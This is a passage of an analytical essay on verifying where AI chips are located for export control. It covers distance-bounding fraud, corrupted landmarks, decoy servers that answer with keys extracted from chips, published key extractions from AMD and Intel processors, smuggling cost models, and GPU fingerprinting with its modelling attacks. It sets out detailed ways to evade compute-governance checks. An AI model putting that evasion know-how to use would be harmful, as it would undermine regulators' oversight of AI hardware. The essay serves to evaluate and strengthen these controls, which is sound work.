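| The timed reply depends on the key | Let the Tokyo host answer on time, and send the chip's signature later |
| The landmark is honest | Have the landmark report 9.33 ms, whatever its clock showed |
| No signal outruns light | Relay the challenge over a faster link |

Nobody seriously doubts the last premise. A regulator who wants the tighter 933 km circle must also assume that the owner has no link faster than optical fibre. Any extra time in the deadline weakens the conclusion.

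The assumption most in doubt is that the key cannot leave the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue for this kind of check, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

### An owner with nothing to lend

In terrorist fraud, the owner computes something for the accomplice, such as a pair of registers, and sends it before the timing starts. To do this, the owner needs access to the device's secrets. Avoine and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of prover. A white-box prover has full access to the device's program and complete control over how it runs. A black-box prover cannot watch the program run or tamper with it.

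Hancke and Kuhn's protocol shows how much this can matter. A distant prover who answers early has to guess only where the two registers differ. If the prover also chooses a nonce, a white-box prover can try nonces until the registers are nearly identical. Avoine and colleagues estimated that a PC of the time could try about 8 million nonces per second. With 20 rounds, roughly one nonce in a million makes the registers identical, so a prover with one second before the timed phase is almost certain to succeed, whereas the usual calculation gives a chance of 1 in 315. With 128 rounds, the best of 8 million nonces would still leave about 35 bits to guess.

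A black-box prover can't search for a good nonce, because the device chooses the nonce itself and never reveals the registers. The owner can help an accomplice only by sending the device messages and passing on its answers, which an outside attacker could also do. Avoine and colleagues conclude that terrorist fraud and mafia fraud are equivalent in this case. The owner of a chip in Shanghai can then only relay messages, and the reply would reach Osaka too late.

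Kılınç and Vaudenay proved a precise version of this in *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* (2018). They split the prover into hardware, which holds the key and always runs its assigned program, and software, which has no secret and may be malicious. An AI chip and its host fit this description well. The cheat wins if the verifier accepts a prover whose hardware is not nearby. The definition doesn't need to forbid the prover from giving away the key, because the prover's software doesn't have it.

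Their theorem states that a protocol resists terrorist fraud exactly when the hardware, treated as the whole prover, resists mafia fraud. In a successful terrorist fraud, the owner's software uses no secret, so an outside attacker could run it against the same hardware and succeed just as often, which would be mafia fraud. Conversely, an owner can use any outside attacker's method, so a successful mafia fraud also gives a successful terrorist fraud. A protocol that resists terrorist fraud also resists distance fraud and distance hijacking, since both are restricted versions of the same game.

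A chip designer has to treat the host as part of a hostile network and check whether the chip alone can withstand a relay attacker. The host may carry messages, but security can't depend on anything it does.

Hiding the key is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the chip computes Hancke and Kuhn's two registers and gives them to the host, which can answer faster. The key never leaves the chip, but the owner can pass the registers to a server in Tokyo, as in ordinary terrorist fraud. The same protocol resists terrorist fraud if the chip keeps the registers, answers the challenges itself, and uses its own nonce so that nobody can query the same registers twice. It then doesn't need any of the methods that expose the owner's key if the owner helps an accomplice.

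Kılınç and Vaudenay accept that some readers will find their assumption too strong, because attackers can learn a real device's secrets from side channels such as its power consumption. They reply that relying on hardware is still more reasonable than relying on a cheat's reluctance to share a key. Nobody can prevent sharing, but a manufacturer can make extraction very expensive. The comparison is fair, but TEE.fail showed that manufacturers haven't always done so.

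Kılınç and Vaudenay also note that security against mafia fraud holds even if the hardware's protection fails. This is useful to a cardholder, because a thief still can't relay an honest person's card, but it helps an export regulator little, because the chip's owner is the person most likely to break into it.

A smuggler with hundreds of chips might extract the key from only one. *Modelling and analysis of a hierarchy of distance bounding attacks* (2018), written with contactless cards and car entry systems in mind, defines a relevant property called uncompromised distance bounding. The definition assumes that the device under test is intact, though others may be compromised. With this property, a stolen key would let the smuggler answer only for that chip, and the other chips' replies would still be good evidence. Each chip would need its own key, because extracting a shared key once would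 compromise all of them.

### Why more landmarks can't replace the key

A regulator cannot avoid the difficulty of protecting the key by doing without one and relying on more landmarks. *Position Based Cryptography*, by Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, proved in 2009 that when devices have no credential except their position, colluding devices can pass as a device at a spot where there is none, however many landmarks take part.

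In a simple example, two landmarks on a straight line are 1,200 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends out a random number. The device must combine the two numbers and send the result to both landmarks. In fact the midpoint is empty, but there are two accomplices, one 150 km to each side of it. Signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, and computation takes no time.

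| Time | An honest device at the midpoint | Two accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both landmarks send their numbers | Both landmarks send their numbers |
| 1.5 ms | | Each receives the nearer landmark's number, keeps it and forwards a copy to the other |
| 2 ms | Receives both numbers and replies | |
| 2.5 ms | | Each receives the copy, combines the numbers and replies to the nearer landmark |
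| 4 ms | Both replies arrive | Both replies arrive |

The accomplices have both numbers half a millisecond later than an honest device would, but each of their replies travels 150 km less, which saves exactly that half-millisecond.

The cheats need one accomplice for each landmark, placed on the line between that landmark and the claimed spot. The copies still arrive in time, because the direct path between two accomplices is never longer than the path through the claimed spot. Requiring a harder computation doesn't help, since the accomplices can do whatever an honest device could. Chandran and colleagues' result holds even if the landmarks have unlimited computing power and the cheats have only ordinary computers.

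Each landmark's distance limit is still correct during this attack, because there is a device within range of each one, but the landmarks have no evidence that it is the same device.

If the reply depends on a key that exists in only one chip, neither accomplice can compute it, so both numbers have to reach the chip. If the chip is 150 km east of the midpoint, it receives the western number half a millisecond late. Its reply also has to travel an extra 150 km back, so it reaches the western landmark one millisecond late. But if each accomplice has a copy of the key, the attack works again.

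Chandran and colleagues mention this solution themselves. The verifiers could give every future prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. The landmark proposal, in which the manufacturer installs a key in each chip, relies on the same assumption.

Another solution relies on limited storage. The landmarks broadcast random data so quickly that the cheats can keep only a fraction of it, so an accomplice cannot save or forward a complete copy. One suggested source is an explosion, whose noise people could measure but not store in full. Owners of AI data centres have too much storage for this to work over a network. A 10-gigabit link delivers 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold more than 13 minutes of the broadcast.

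*Private proofs of when and where* (2026) names the same two solutions and adds a third, quantum communication. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so an accomplice couldn't keep one copy and forward another. But ordinary internet equipment doesn't preserve quantum states, and AI chips can't process them.

Keeping the landmarks' locations secret gives only limited protection. Chandran and colleagues found attacks on some wireless protocols that use hidden or moving base stations. The attacks apply when the device learns whether it has passed, and a chip's owner would usually learn that, especially if a failed check meant losing an operating licence. Of these solutions, then, only a protected key looks practical for AI chips.

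### If someone takes over a landmark

Even a perfectly protected key does not help if the landmark reports a false time. *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for checking where cloud companies keep backup copies. According to IAPS, it showed that manipulating a third of the landmarks could shift the computed position by about 700 km. That is more than the roughly 600 km between Seoul and Qingdao, in China, but much less than the 1,760 km between Tokyo and Shanghai.

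The 700 km figure applies to positions computed from many landmarks' measurements, where honest landmarks limit the effect of false reports. A check that relies on one landmark has no such protection. Whoever controls the Osaka landmark could report 9.33 ms for every chip it checks, wherever in the world the chip is.

An attacker could also leave the measurements alone and leak the landmark's challenges in advance, so the chip could answer early. The landmark's records would be accurate, making the fraud harder to discover in an audit.

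Placing landmarks closer to the chips tightens the distance limits but can also put the landmarks within an attacker's reach. IAPS points out that landmarks in China would improve position estimates there, but would also let the Chinese military attack them physically as well as over the network. A check that only has to show that chips are outside China can avoid that risk by keeping its landmarks there too.

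*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tolerates some dishonest landmarks. The system is for blockchain networks, where strangers' computers have to check one another's locations. The landmark computers, called challengers, report their own positions, and some may lie about those too.

A cheat can only delay a signed reply, so an honest challenger's estimate of the greatest possible distance can be too large but not too small. A corrupt challenger can report anything, and the danger is a report that makes the distance too small.

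In a system with ten challengers, of which up to three may be corrupt, each challenger's estimate defines a circle that should contain the device. The usual method takes the area where all ten circles overlap, so a single false circle can exclude the device's position. BFT-PoLoc instead takes the area covered by at least seven circles. At least seven challengers are honest and their circles all contain the device, so the device is in this area whatever the others report.

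The system then calculates how far the device could be from its claimed location in each direction. For a challenger at distance *x* from the claimed location, whose circle has radius *D*, the limit is

*R* = √(*D*² − *x*² sin² *α*) − *x* cos *α*,

where *α* is the angle between the chosen direction and the line from the challenger through the claimed location. For a chip supposedly in Tokyo, the Osaka landmark has *x* = 400 km and *D* = 933 km. Directly away from Osaka, *α* is 0 and the chip could be up to 533 km beyond Tokyo. In the opposite direction, *α* is 180 degrees and the chip could be up to 1,333 km from Tokyo, well past Osaka.

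If up to f challengers may be corrupt, BFT-PoLoc discards the f smallest limits in each direction and uses the smallest one left. The largest result over all directions is the device's uncertainty. Sheng and colleagues prove that the device can't be farther than this from its claimed location if no honest challenger underestimates its distance.

The drawback is a less precise position, or the need for many more landmarks. In tests with 450 challengers, the uncertainty was below 100 km for about 45 per cent of honest devices and below 1,000 km for about 95 per cent. IAPS's plan has far fewer landmarks, and where a city has only one nearby, there are no other nearby measurements to check it against.

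Sheng and colleagues also assume that corrupt challengers are spread at random. A smuggler who wanted a chip to appear to be in Tokyo would instead target the landmarks near Tokyo, and might control most of those while controlling very few of the landmarks worldwide.

The circles depend on ordinary network speeds. In the calibration data, a 30 ms round trip corresponded to distances of roughly 400 to 1,500 km, but a signal in straight fibre could cover 3,000 km each way in that time. A cheat with a fast private line could therefore be outside an honest challenger's circle, which is also possible with IAPS's calibration curve.

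BFT-PoLoc also assumes that the device's key is in only one place. The device signs its replies, but the owner of an ordinary computer can copy the signing key to a rented server at the claimed location. The server could then reply in the computer's place, and the challengers would be wrong about where the computer is even if all of them were honest.

Fewer landmarks would be enough if the device had less freedom to vary its delays. Shmatikov and Wang's *Secure Verification of Location Claims with Simultaneous Distance Modification* describes wireless protocols in which every landmark times the same broadcast, so a device that delays the broadcast adds the same distance to every measurement. With four honest landmarks at the corners of a rectangle, no false location fits all the altered distances. But an AI chip's owner isn't restricted in this way, because each landmark gets a separate reply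 through the owner's router, which can delay each reply by a different amount.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If all five premises hold, a quick reply shows where one chip was at one moment. Avoine and colleagues' definition of distance checking requires only that the prover be close enough at some point in the protocol. For the Tokyo chip, that point falls within a 9.33 ms exchange, and the owner could put the chip on a flight to Shanghai the same afternoon. If the landmark checks once a month, the move might go undetected for a month. An owner who knew the schedule could bring the chip back for each check, although that would hardly be practical with racks of heavy servers.

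IAPS suggests comparing each reply with the chip's earlier ones. If the usual round trip rises from 9 to 12 ms, or falls to 6, the chip may have moved, even if it still passes the location check. A change in internet routing can have the same effect, so a shift justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the chip moved.

The landmark cannot time a chip that is silent or switched off. If 950 of a company's 1,000 registered chips pass, the regulator has no evidence of where the other 50 are. They could be in storage, broken, or working in Shanghai on a network that blocks the landmark's messages. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech alternative: inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. That would cover switched-off chips, but the inspectors would need access to the building.

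Passing the check also doesn't rule out a relay inside the permitted area. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a military radar that identifies friendly aircraft by their replies. An enemy aircraft could pass as friendly by using the replies of a friendly aircraft within the radar's range. A relay between two Japanese cities does no harm if a regulator only wants to know whether a chip is in Japan. But if the export licence names a particular data centre in Tokyo, the chip could be in Nagoya and still answer the Osaka landmark in time.

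The key also does not identify who is using the chip. A company in Shanghai could rent a chip in Tokyo, send it data over the internet and download the trained model. The network delay of a few tens of milliseconds would not matter for a training job that runs for weeks. The chip would pass every check, and the regulator would correctly conclude that it was in Tokyo. To identify the customer, the regulator would need the cloud provider's records and would have to trust that the provider had checked its customers' identities.

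## When the key is extracted: a decoy near the landmark

Suppose a company buys an AI chip for a data centre in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and registers it at that address. It then secretly ships the chip to Shenzhen, in China, in violation of export rules. The nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 25 km from the data centre, and accepts only replies that arrive within 1 ms. Signals can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a device that answers a fresh challenge that quickly must be within 150 km of the landmark, which rules out anywhere in China.

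The company leaves a device in Johor Bahru to deal with the landmark's challenges. Whether this works depends on which key the device holds.

A server with no key can only forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and return the reply. The signal has to travel about 2,600 km each way, and the round trip takes 26 ms over straight fibre and more than 17 ms over any link. The reply therefore arrives far too late to pass as coming from a chip near the landmark.

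The company could leave another genuine AI chip in Johor Bahru instead. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia gives each GPU an identity. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the silicon, where only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software that verifies the GPU follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's own and uses an online service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.

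The substitute chip can therefore answer within 1 ms, but only under its own identity. Its answer shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is near Singapore, but not that it is the chip being checked. The substitute could help the attack only if it signed a record supplied by its host, which a well-designed chip would not do.

If the company has a copy of the diverted chip's key, the device in Johor Bahru can answer immediately as that chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe this attack in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. An owner reads the chip's private key, loads it onto another chip that can run the same protocol, and puts that chip where the original is supposed to be. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, use the term "decoy" for the device left behind.

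The decoy doesn't have to be an AI chip, unless the check includes work that only an AI chip can do, because an ordinary server can compute a signature. One server could also stand in for a whole shipment of chips, since even at 48 bytes a key, 1,000 keys take up less than 50 kilobytes.

The chip in Shenzhen plays no further part, and the decoy keeps working for as long as the landmarks accept the key.

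### Why every landmark agrees with the decoy

All the landmark's measurements are correct during this attack. The decoy is in Johor Bahru, it receives each challenge, and its replies travel 25 km. The only error is attributing those replies to the diverted chip.

Adding landmarks therefore doesn't help. The circle around a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, would also contain Johor Bahru, and so would the circle around a third in Bangkok. A single decoy can pass the checks from any number of landmarks because it is at the registered spot, whereas accomplices without a key need one device for each landmark. Methods that look for inconsistencies between landmarks' results, such as the one Sheng and colleagues designed to cope with corrupt landmarks, would find none.

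Tighter timing doesn't help either. If the regulator put a landmark in the data centre itself and demanded a reply within 10 microseconds, the answering device would have to be within 1.5 km. But that device is the decoy, so the check would still give no information about Shenzhen.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest backing up the timing with other evidence, such as the route messages take through the internet, internet providers' records, or authenticated satellite signals from an antenna near the chip. These are useful against a relay, whose traffic has to go somewhere else, but a decoy has a normal internet connection in Johor Bahru, and an antenna next to it would report the expected position.

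The decoy can also match the chip's past response times. If the chip used to reply in 0.6 ms and the decoy needs only 0.4 ms, the decoy can wait 0.2 ms before answering, and a regulator comparing this month's times with last month's would see no change.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend many landmarks and many measurements to counter attacks that use unusually fast links. They offer no such remedy for a copied key, and conclude that the scheme needs chips whose private keys the owner can't read.

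### Physical attacks on Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia does not claim that its chips can keep a secret from a determined owner with a laboratory. Its white paper on confidential computing, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The stated aim for basic attacks is to prevent equipment that taps the connections between components from reading data or code. The list does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks.

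Gu and colleagues give opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside as an example of an out-of-scope attack. They consider this technically difficult and very likely to damage the silicon permanently, because modern GPUs have many dense, protective layers. But a smuggler owns the chip and can work on it for as long as the regulator's schedule allows.

Tee and Happel conclude that adversaries with physical access might be able to extract the keys using specialised laboratory equipment. They base this on the white paper's exclusions and on research into other chips, and did not extract a GPU key themselves.

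No one appears to have published an extraction of an Nvidia GPU's device identity key. (The keys extracted in TEE.fail came from Intel processors.) This is only mildly reassuring, because Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, so researchers have had only a few years to attack it. An intelligence agency or smuggler who extracted a key would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

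### Keys that researchers have extracted from other processors

AMD's server processors are probably the closest comparison. Like Nvidia's GPUs, they contain a separate security processor, which signs attestations using secrets fused into the silicon. AMD had advertised that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not read customers' protected data. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, extracted the attestation keys from all three generations of AMD processors that then offered this protection.

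The equipment cost about $42. The researchers needed physical access to the processor, and it took them less than four hours to prepare one model for the attack. As proof, they used the extracted keys to sign the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone could check against AMD's public keys. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX in an attack they called WireTap. SecurityWeek reports that the attack required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers had the key within 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", which a decoy has to do.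 WireTap affected third-generation Xeon processors with an older type of memory, and Chuang and colleagues extended it to newer processors in TEE.fail.

Neither result shows that anyone can do the same to a GPU. WireTap requires access to memory modules separate from the processor, whereas an H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an Nvidia patent for a circuit that would detect the kind of interference they used. They thought the circuit promising but warned that it might miss some interference. The patent also doesn't show that any particular GPU contains the circuit.

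Still, AMD and Intel are experienced manufacturers, and the equipment that defeated their protection cost far less than a server. It would be unwise for a location check to assume that Nvidia's key can't be extracted. A well-funded laboratory could probably extract one eventually, but nobody outside Nvidia has good evidence on whether it could do so cheaply, repeatedly and without ruining the chip.

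### The smuggler needs the chip to survive

An attacker who wants to deceive cloud customers can use any chip's key, even if extracting it ruins the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that such an attacker could buy an AMD processor just to extract its key, then use the key against customers whose data is on other machines.

The company in Johor Bahru has a harder task because it must extract the key from the particular chip it is sending to Shenzhen and leave that chip working. If extraction destroys the chip, the company can still make a perfect decoy, but it has no working chip to send.

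AMD's processors survived key extraction, and in one of Buhren and Krachenfels' scenarios, the attacker's server goes on to host customers' virtual machines. GPUs might survive at a very different rate if the attack required opening their packages.

The company can ship the chip first, extract its key in Shenzhen and send the key back over the internet. It has as long to do this as the regulator lets a registered chip stay silent. If extraction took 45 minutes per chip, as it did in the WireTap attack on an Intel server, one workbench running day and night would need about 31 days for 1,000 chips. A hundred workbenches could process 100,000 chips in the same time. A shorter limit on silence would make this harder.

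### A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips

If each chip has a different key, a smuggler has to extract a key from every chip whose location they want to hide. This is an advantage over some other proposed controls, such as limits on how many chips can be connected to train a model. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips could defeat those limits by carrying data between supposedly separate groups.

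The resulting cost can be written as a simple formula. Let *N* be the number of chips, *p* the price the company pays for each, and *m* the smuggling margin, which is the extra amount per chip that a buyer in the prohibited country pays, after transport and bribes. Let *F* be the one-off cost of developing the extraction, *c* the cost of attempting it on each chip, and *f* the fraction of chips that it ruins. The company's profit is

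*N* × [(1 − *f*)(*p* + *m*) − *p* − *c*] − *F*,

which simplifies to

*N* × [*m* − *f*(*p* + *m*) − *c*] − *F*.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the formula. Each chip costs $30,000, the margin is $15,000 per chip, and developing the extraction costs $2 million. Without a location check, smuggling 1,000 chips would earn $15 million.

| Cost per attempt | Chips ruined | Result for 1,000 chips | Result for 100 chips |
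|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | Profit of $9.75 million | Loss of $0.83 million |
| $1,000 | 20% | Profit of $3 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
| $10,000 | 5% | Profit of $0.75 million | Loss of $1.73 million |
| $10,000 | 20% | Loss of $6 million | Loss of $2.4 million |

The failure rate matters a great deal because every ruined chip costs the company its purchase price and the lost margin. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 per cent cuts the company's profit by $6.75 million, as much as adding $6,750 to the cost of every attempt. At $1,000 per attempt, the company loses money once extraction ruins more than about 27 per cent of the chips. A manufacturer can therefore deter smugglers without making the key impossible to extract, if most attempts destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart mention, for example, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering.

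A chip that is ruined before the company extracts its key also leaves a gap in the register, because no decoy can respond in its place. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so 50 dead chips out of 1,000 might pass for ordinary breakdowns, though 200 would be harder to explain.

Small dealers do badly in the table because they have to spread the $2 million development cost over only 100 chips. But they would not have to pay it if someone else published the method or sold it as a service. Buhren and Krachenfels released their code under an open-source licence. With no development cost, a dealer with 100 chips would make $1.18 million in the cheapest case.

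The formula also assumes that the company wants to go unnoticed. It could instead save the cost of extraction by shipping the chips and letting them miss their checks. A shell company that plans to disappear within months has little use for a decoy. The cost of extraction deters smugglers only if the regulator reacts to missed checks quickly enough to make them costly.

### When one failure exposes many keys

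The cost of extraction grows with the number of chips only if someone has to attack each chip separately. A flaw in the firmware that handles the signing key could let owners use software alone to copy keys from every chip that runs that firmware. In the fleet example, extraction would then cost almost nothing and ruin no chips, and the company's profit would return to nearly $15 million.

Buhren and Krachenfels recount that in 2019, researchers found firmware flaws in AMD's first-generation Epyc server processors that let an attacker extract the attestation key. Correcting the firmware wasn't enough, because AMD had no way to revoke such a key and any copy already made would remain valid.

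AMD's later design ties the key to the firmware version. The chip starts with a fused secret and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, 255 − *v* times, where *v* is the version number. That is 252 times for version 3 and 251 times for version 4. (The real scheme repeats this for several firmware components.) Someone who steals the version 3 secret can apply the function once more to get the version 2 secret, but would have to reverse it to get the version 4 secret. After the firmware is updated to version 4, a verifier can make the stolen secret useless by refusing older keys.

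This works against a firmware flaw, but it did not work against Buhren and Krachenfels' physical attack, which gave them secrets they could use to compute the keys for every possible version. They suggest making the key depend on the firmware's contents instead of its version number, so that a chip running tampered firmware would produce a worthless key. However, even a harmless update would then change the key.

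Nvidia's attestation key seems closer to this suggestion. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives it from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. If a flaw exposed only that key, the regulator could require corrected firmware and stop accepting the old key. A company with chips in Shenzhen would then have to update them and extract the keys again. But the device identity key never changes, and the GPU uses it to certify the attestation key. Anyone who copied the identity key could certify a new attestation key after every update, so a decoy could keep answering for the rest of the chip's life.

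The manufacturer's signing key could leak too. One of Nvidia's internal authorities signs each GPU's identity certificate. A thief with that authority's key could produce valid certificates for chips that don't exist. If the landmarks accepted any Nvidia certificate with the right serial number, the thief could make decoys for every chip on the register without physical access to any of them. A regulator can prevent this by recording each chip's public key when the chip leaves the factory, because the forged certificate would contain a different key.

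That record would not help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the chips' secret keys, or a master secret from which it generated them all, and either leaked. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that no such copies exist, because most of Nvidia's system is proprietary. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of its design from open-source drivers, patents and their own experiments. A regulator that planned to rely on the keys would need to inspect how the manufacturer creates them.

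Extracting one shared secret can expose a whole system. Secret Network is a blockchain that uses Intel's SGX to keep transactions confidential. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers obtained the consensus seed, a secret that protected the whole network. They could then decrypt the message in any transaction, and they set up a service to demonstrate this.

A shared failure would be hard to recover from. Nvidia's revocation service can cancel an individual certificate, but if a flaw may have exposed every key of one model, the regulator must either accept keys that smugglers may have copied or reject them all, which would make every honest owner of that model fail the location check too.

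### Would the cost of extraction deter smugglers?

The argument for relying on keys anyway is that most smugglers are traders who want a quick profit. The men who allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers used a method that cost almost nothing. If smugglers had to run a hardware laboratory, risk ruining expensive chips and keep a decoy running for years, many would give up. A check that stops most smugglers is useful even if it can't stop them all, and O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to keep several layers of defence.

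Critics can reply that the buyers who matter most are not looking for a profit. Scher and Thiergart, who consider agreements between countries, assume that attempts to cheat will come from well-resourced states. In discussing confidential tests of AI models, they also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against such an adversary.

The fleet example shows how little the smuggling margin matters to a buyer like that. For a buyer that wants to use the chips, the cost of each working chip is

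(*p* + *c* + *F*/*N*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and half of the 1,000 chips are ruined. A trader would abandon the project. A state would have 500 working chips for $42 million, or $84,000 each, which is 2.8 times the invented purchase price. A state that couldn't get the chips any other way might well accept that. Even at $100,000 per attempt, the total would be $132 million, or $264,000 per working chip.

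The argument about deterrence is therefore convincing for independent traders but weak for states. It also depends on the two not working together. Once a state laboratory has paid to develop an extraction method, it can offer the method to any trader who brings it chips, which removes the trader's largest cost. The trader would deliver the chips to the laboratory, receive the keys by email, and put the keys on a server in Johor Bahru.

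## Ways to tell the genuine chip from a decoy

The server in Johor Bahru passes the location check because the landmark requires only a prompt signature, which anyone with the key can produce. To expose the server, a regulator has to require something the key can't provide, such as a physical quirk of one particular piece of silicon. The regulator could also require the chip itself, either delivered to an embassy or switched on in front of an inspector. The manufacturer can also try to stop anyone from extracting the key by sealing the chip in an enclosure that reacts when someone opens it.

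### Fingerprints from a race inside the GPU

Small manufacturing differences make some circuits in a chip slightly faster than the same circuits in another chip of the same model. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is hardware that turns these differences into a repeatable answer to each challenge. The answer comes from the hardware, so there is no stored key to copy. Tee and Happel propose using PUFs to identify GPUs during location checks.

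They build on 2025 work by Hohentanner and colleagues, who fingerprinted GPUs by the order in which threads reach a shared counter. (A thread is one of the many strands of a program that a GPU runs at the same time.) Each thread reads the counter and adds 1 to it, so the first to arrive reads 0, the next reads 1, and so on. The order of arrival varies from one GPU to another.

If the race never changed, an owner could save the result and replay it after shipping the chip to China. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a seed, a number that changes how the race runs.

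1. Before the chip goes on sale, someone runs the race on it with many random seeds and stores the results.
2. After the sale, the landmark sends the chip one of those seeds and starts its clock.
3. The seed determines which thread races in each of the GPU's multiprocessors, the blocks of circuitry that run threads, and how long that thread waits before going to the counter. Both change from round to round.
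4. The GPU returns the counter values from every round. The landmark compares them with the stored results for that chip and seed, and checks how long the reply took.

To compare two fingerprints, the landmark subtracts one from the other, entry by entry, and adds up the sizes of the differences. If one fingerprint began 3, 7, 5 and another 4, 7, 2, the distance between them over those three entries would be 1 + 0 + 3 = 4.

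Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud provider and ran the race 10 times on each GPU with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the right GPU every time (the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 98.5 per cent). In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

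These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 or more GPUs, which form about 5 billion pairs, and some of those pairs are likely to be much more alike than any pair in the test. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more fingerprints, before sale and at each check.

A regulator would also use the fingerprints differently, because it already knows which chip should be responding and has to decide whether the fingerprint it receives is close enough to that chip's record. A cut-off that is too loose could let another GPU pass, but one that is too strict will reject genuine chips, since fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally vary a lot.

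Drift would make the cut-off harder to set. The first recording takes place before sale, and the check might come years later in a hot data centre on another continent. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and ageing. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes. A regulator could tolerate larger differences, but that would make a fingerprint easier to imitate.

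The landmark can use each seed only once per chip, so the stored results run out. At 2.9 seconds per run, recording eight runs for each of 60 seeds would take about 23 minutes per chip, enough for monthly checks over five years. Daily checks would need nearly 12 hours of recording. The list of seeds must also stay secret, and each chip should have its own list. If 1,000 chips shared one, their owner could take a seed that the landmark had sent to one chip, run it on the other 999 and save the answers.

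### Why the race is a poor distance check

The landmark's clock has to run while the GPU computes its fingerprint, which takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who finished the computation 1 per cent faster would gain 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor Bahru, so a speed-up of 0.9 per cent would offset the signal's travel time between them. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might achieve this by improving the code or overclocking the chip (running it above its normal speed).

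The server in Johor Bahru could then forward the seed to Shenzhen, let the real chip run the race, and return a genuine fingerprint on time, without having to imitate anything. The fingerprint stops an attacker from passing the check with only a copied key, but the timing is too loose to catch a relay.

Combining the slow fingerprint with a fast signature doesn't solve this. If the landmark times only the signature, the decoy can sign with the copied key while the chip in Shenzhen supplies the fingerprint later. The GPU could instead compute the fingerprint before the timed phase and use it as a secret for a quick exchange, but this fails if the host can read the fingerprint. The owner can then send it to Johor Bahru before timing starts, just as a dishonest prover can give an accomplice the registers in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

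A shorter race would help, because a 1 per cent speed-up in a 29 ms race would gain only 0.29 ms, or 29 km. But it would also provide less data for telling GPUs apart, and Tee and Happel report accuracy only for the 2.9-second version.

Even a loosely timed fingerprint check would make smuggling less convenient, because the chip in Shenzhen would have to stay reachable and interrupt its work whenever the landmark sends a seed. If the landmark checks only a key, a decoy with a copy of that key never has to contact the real chip again. The buyer may also not want to depend on a permanent connection to the smuggler's server.

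### Imitating the race in software

The decoy would not need that connection if it could predict the fingerprint. PUF researchers call this a modelling attack. The standard example of a target is the arbiter PUF, a circuit in which two electrical signals race through a chain of switches. The challenge sets the switches, and the reply is a single bit that records which signal arrived first.

Nobody can manufacture a second circuit with exactly the same delays, but software can imitate the behaviour of the basic design. In that design, the final gap between the two signals is the sum of the small amounts added by each switch. An attacker who collects enough challenges and replies can estimate those amounts and predict the reply to a new challenge. Researchers have done this with ordinary machine-learning methods.

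The race inside a GPU is more complicated than the one in an arbiter PUF, which may make it harder to predict. But Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error, because the workings of Nvidia's GPUs are proprietary, so their results give little indication of how hard the function would be to simulate. They say that finding out would probably take several rounds of attack and redesign, and that inside knowledge of the GPUs would help greatly.

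The owner can run the race about 30,000 times a day on a single chip, with any seeds they like, which gives them plenty of data for training a predictive model. The decoy would have nearly 3 seconds to compute its prediction and could use another GPU. The prediction wouldn't have to be exact, because the landmark must tolerate some variation from the genuine chip.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones would still have to worry about the next. This could be a useful deterrent, but the landmark needs earlier results to compare with, so someone would have to run each secret function on every chip before sale and keep the function hidden until it was needed. The landmark could use a newly invented function on chips already abroad only if it had another way to confirm that it was recording results from the genuine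 chips.

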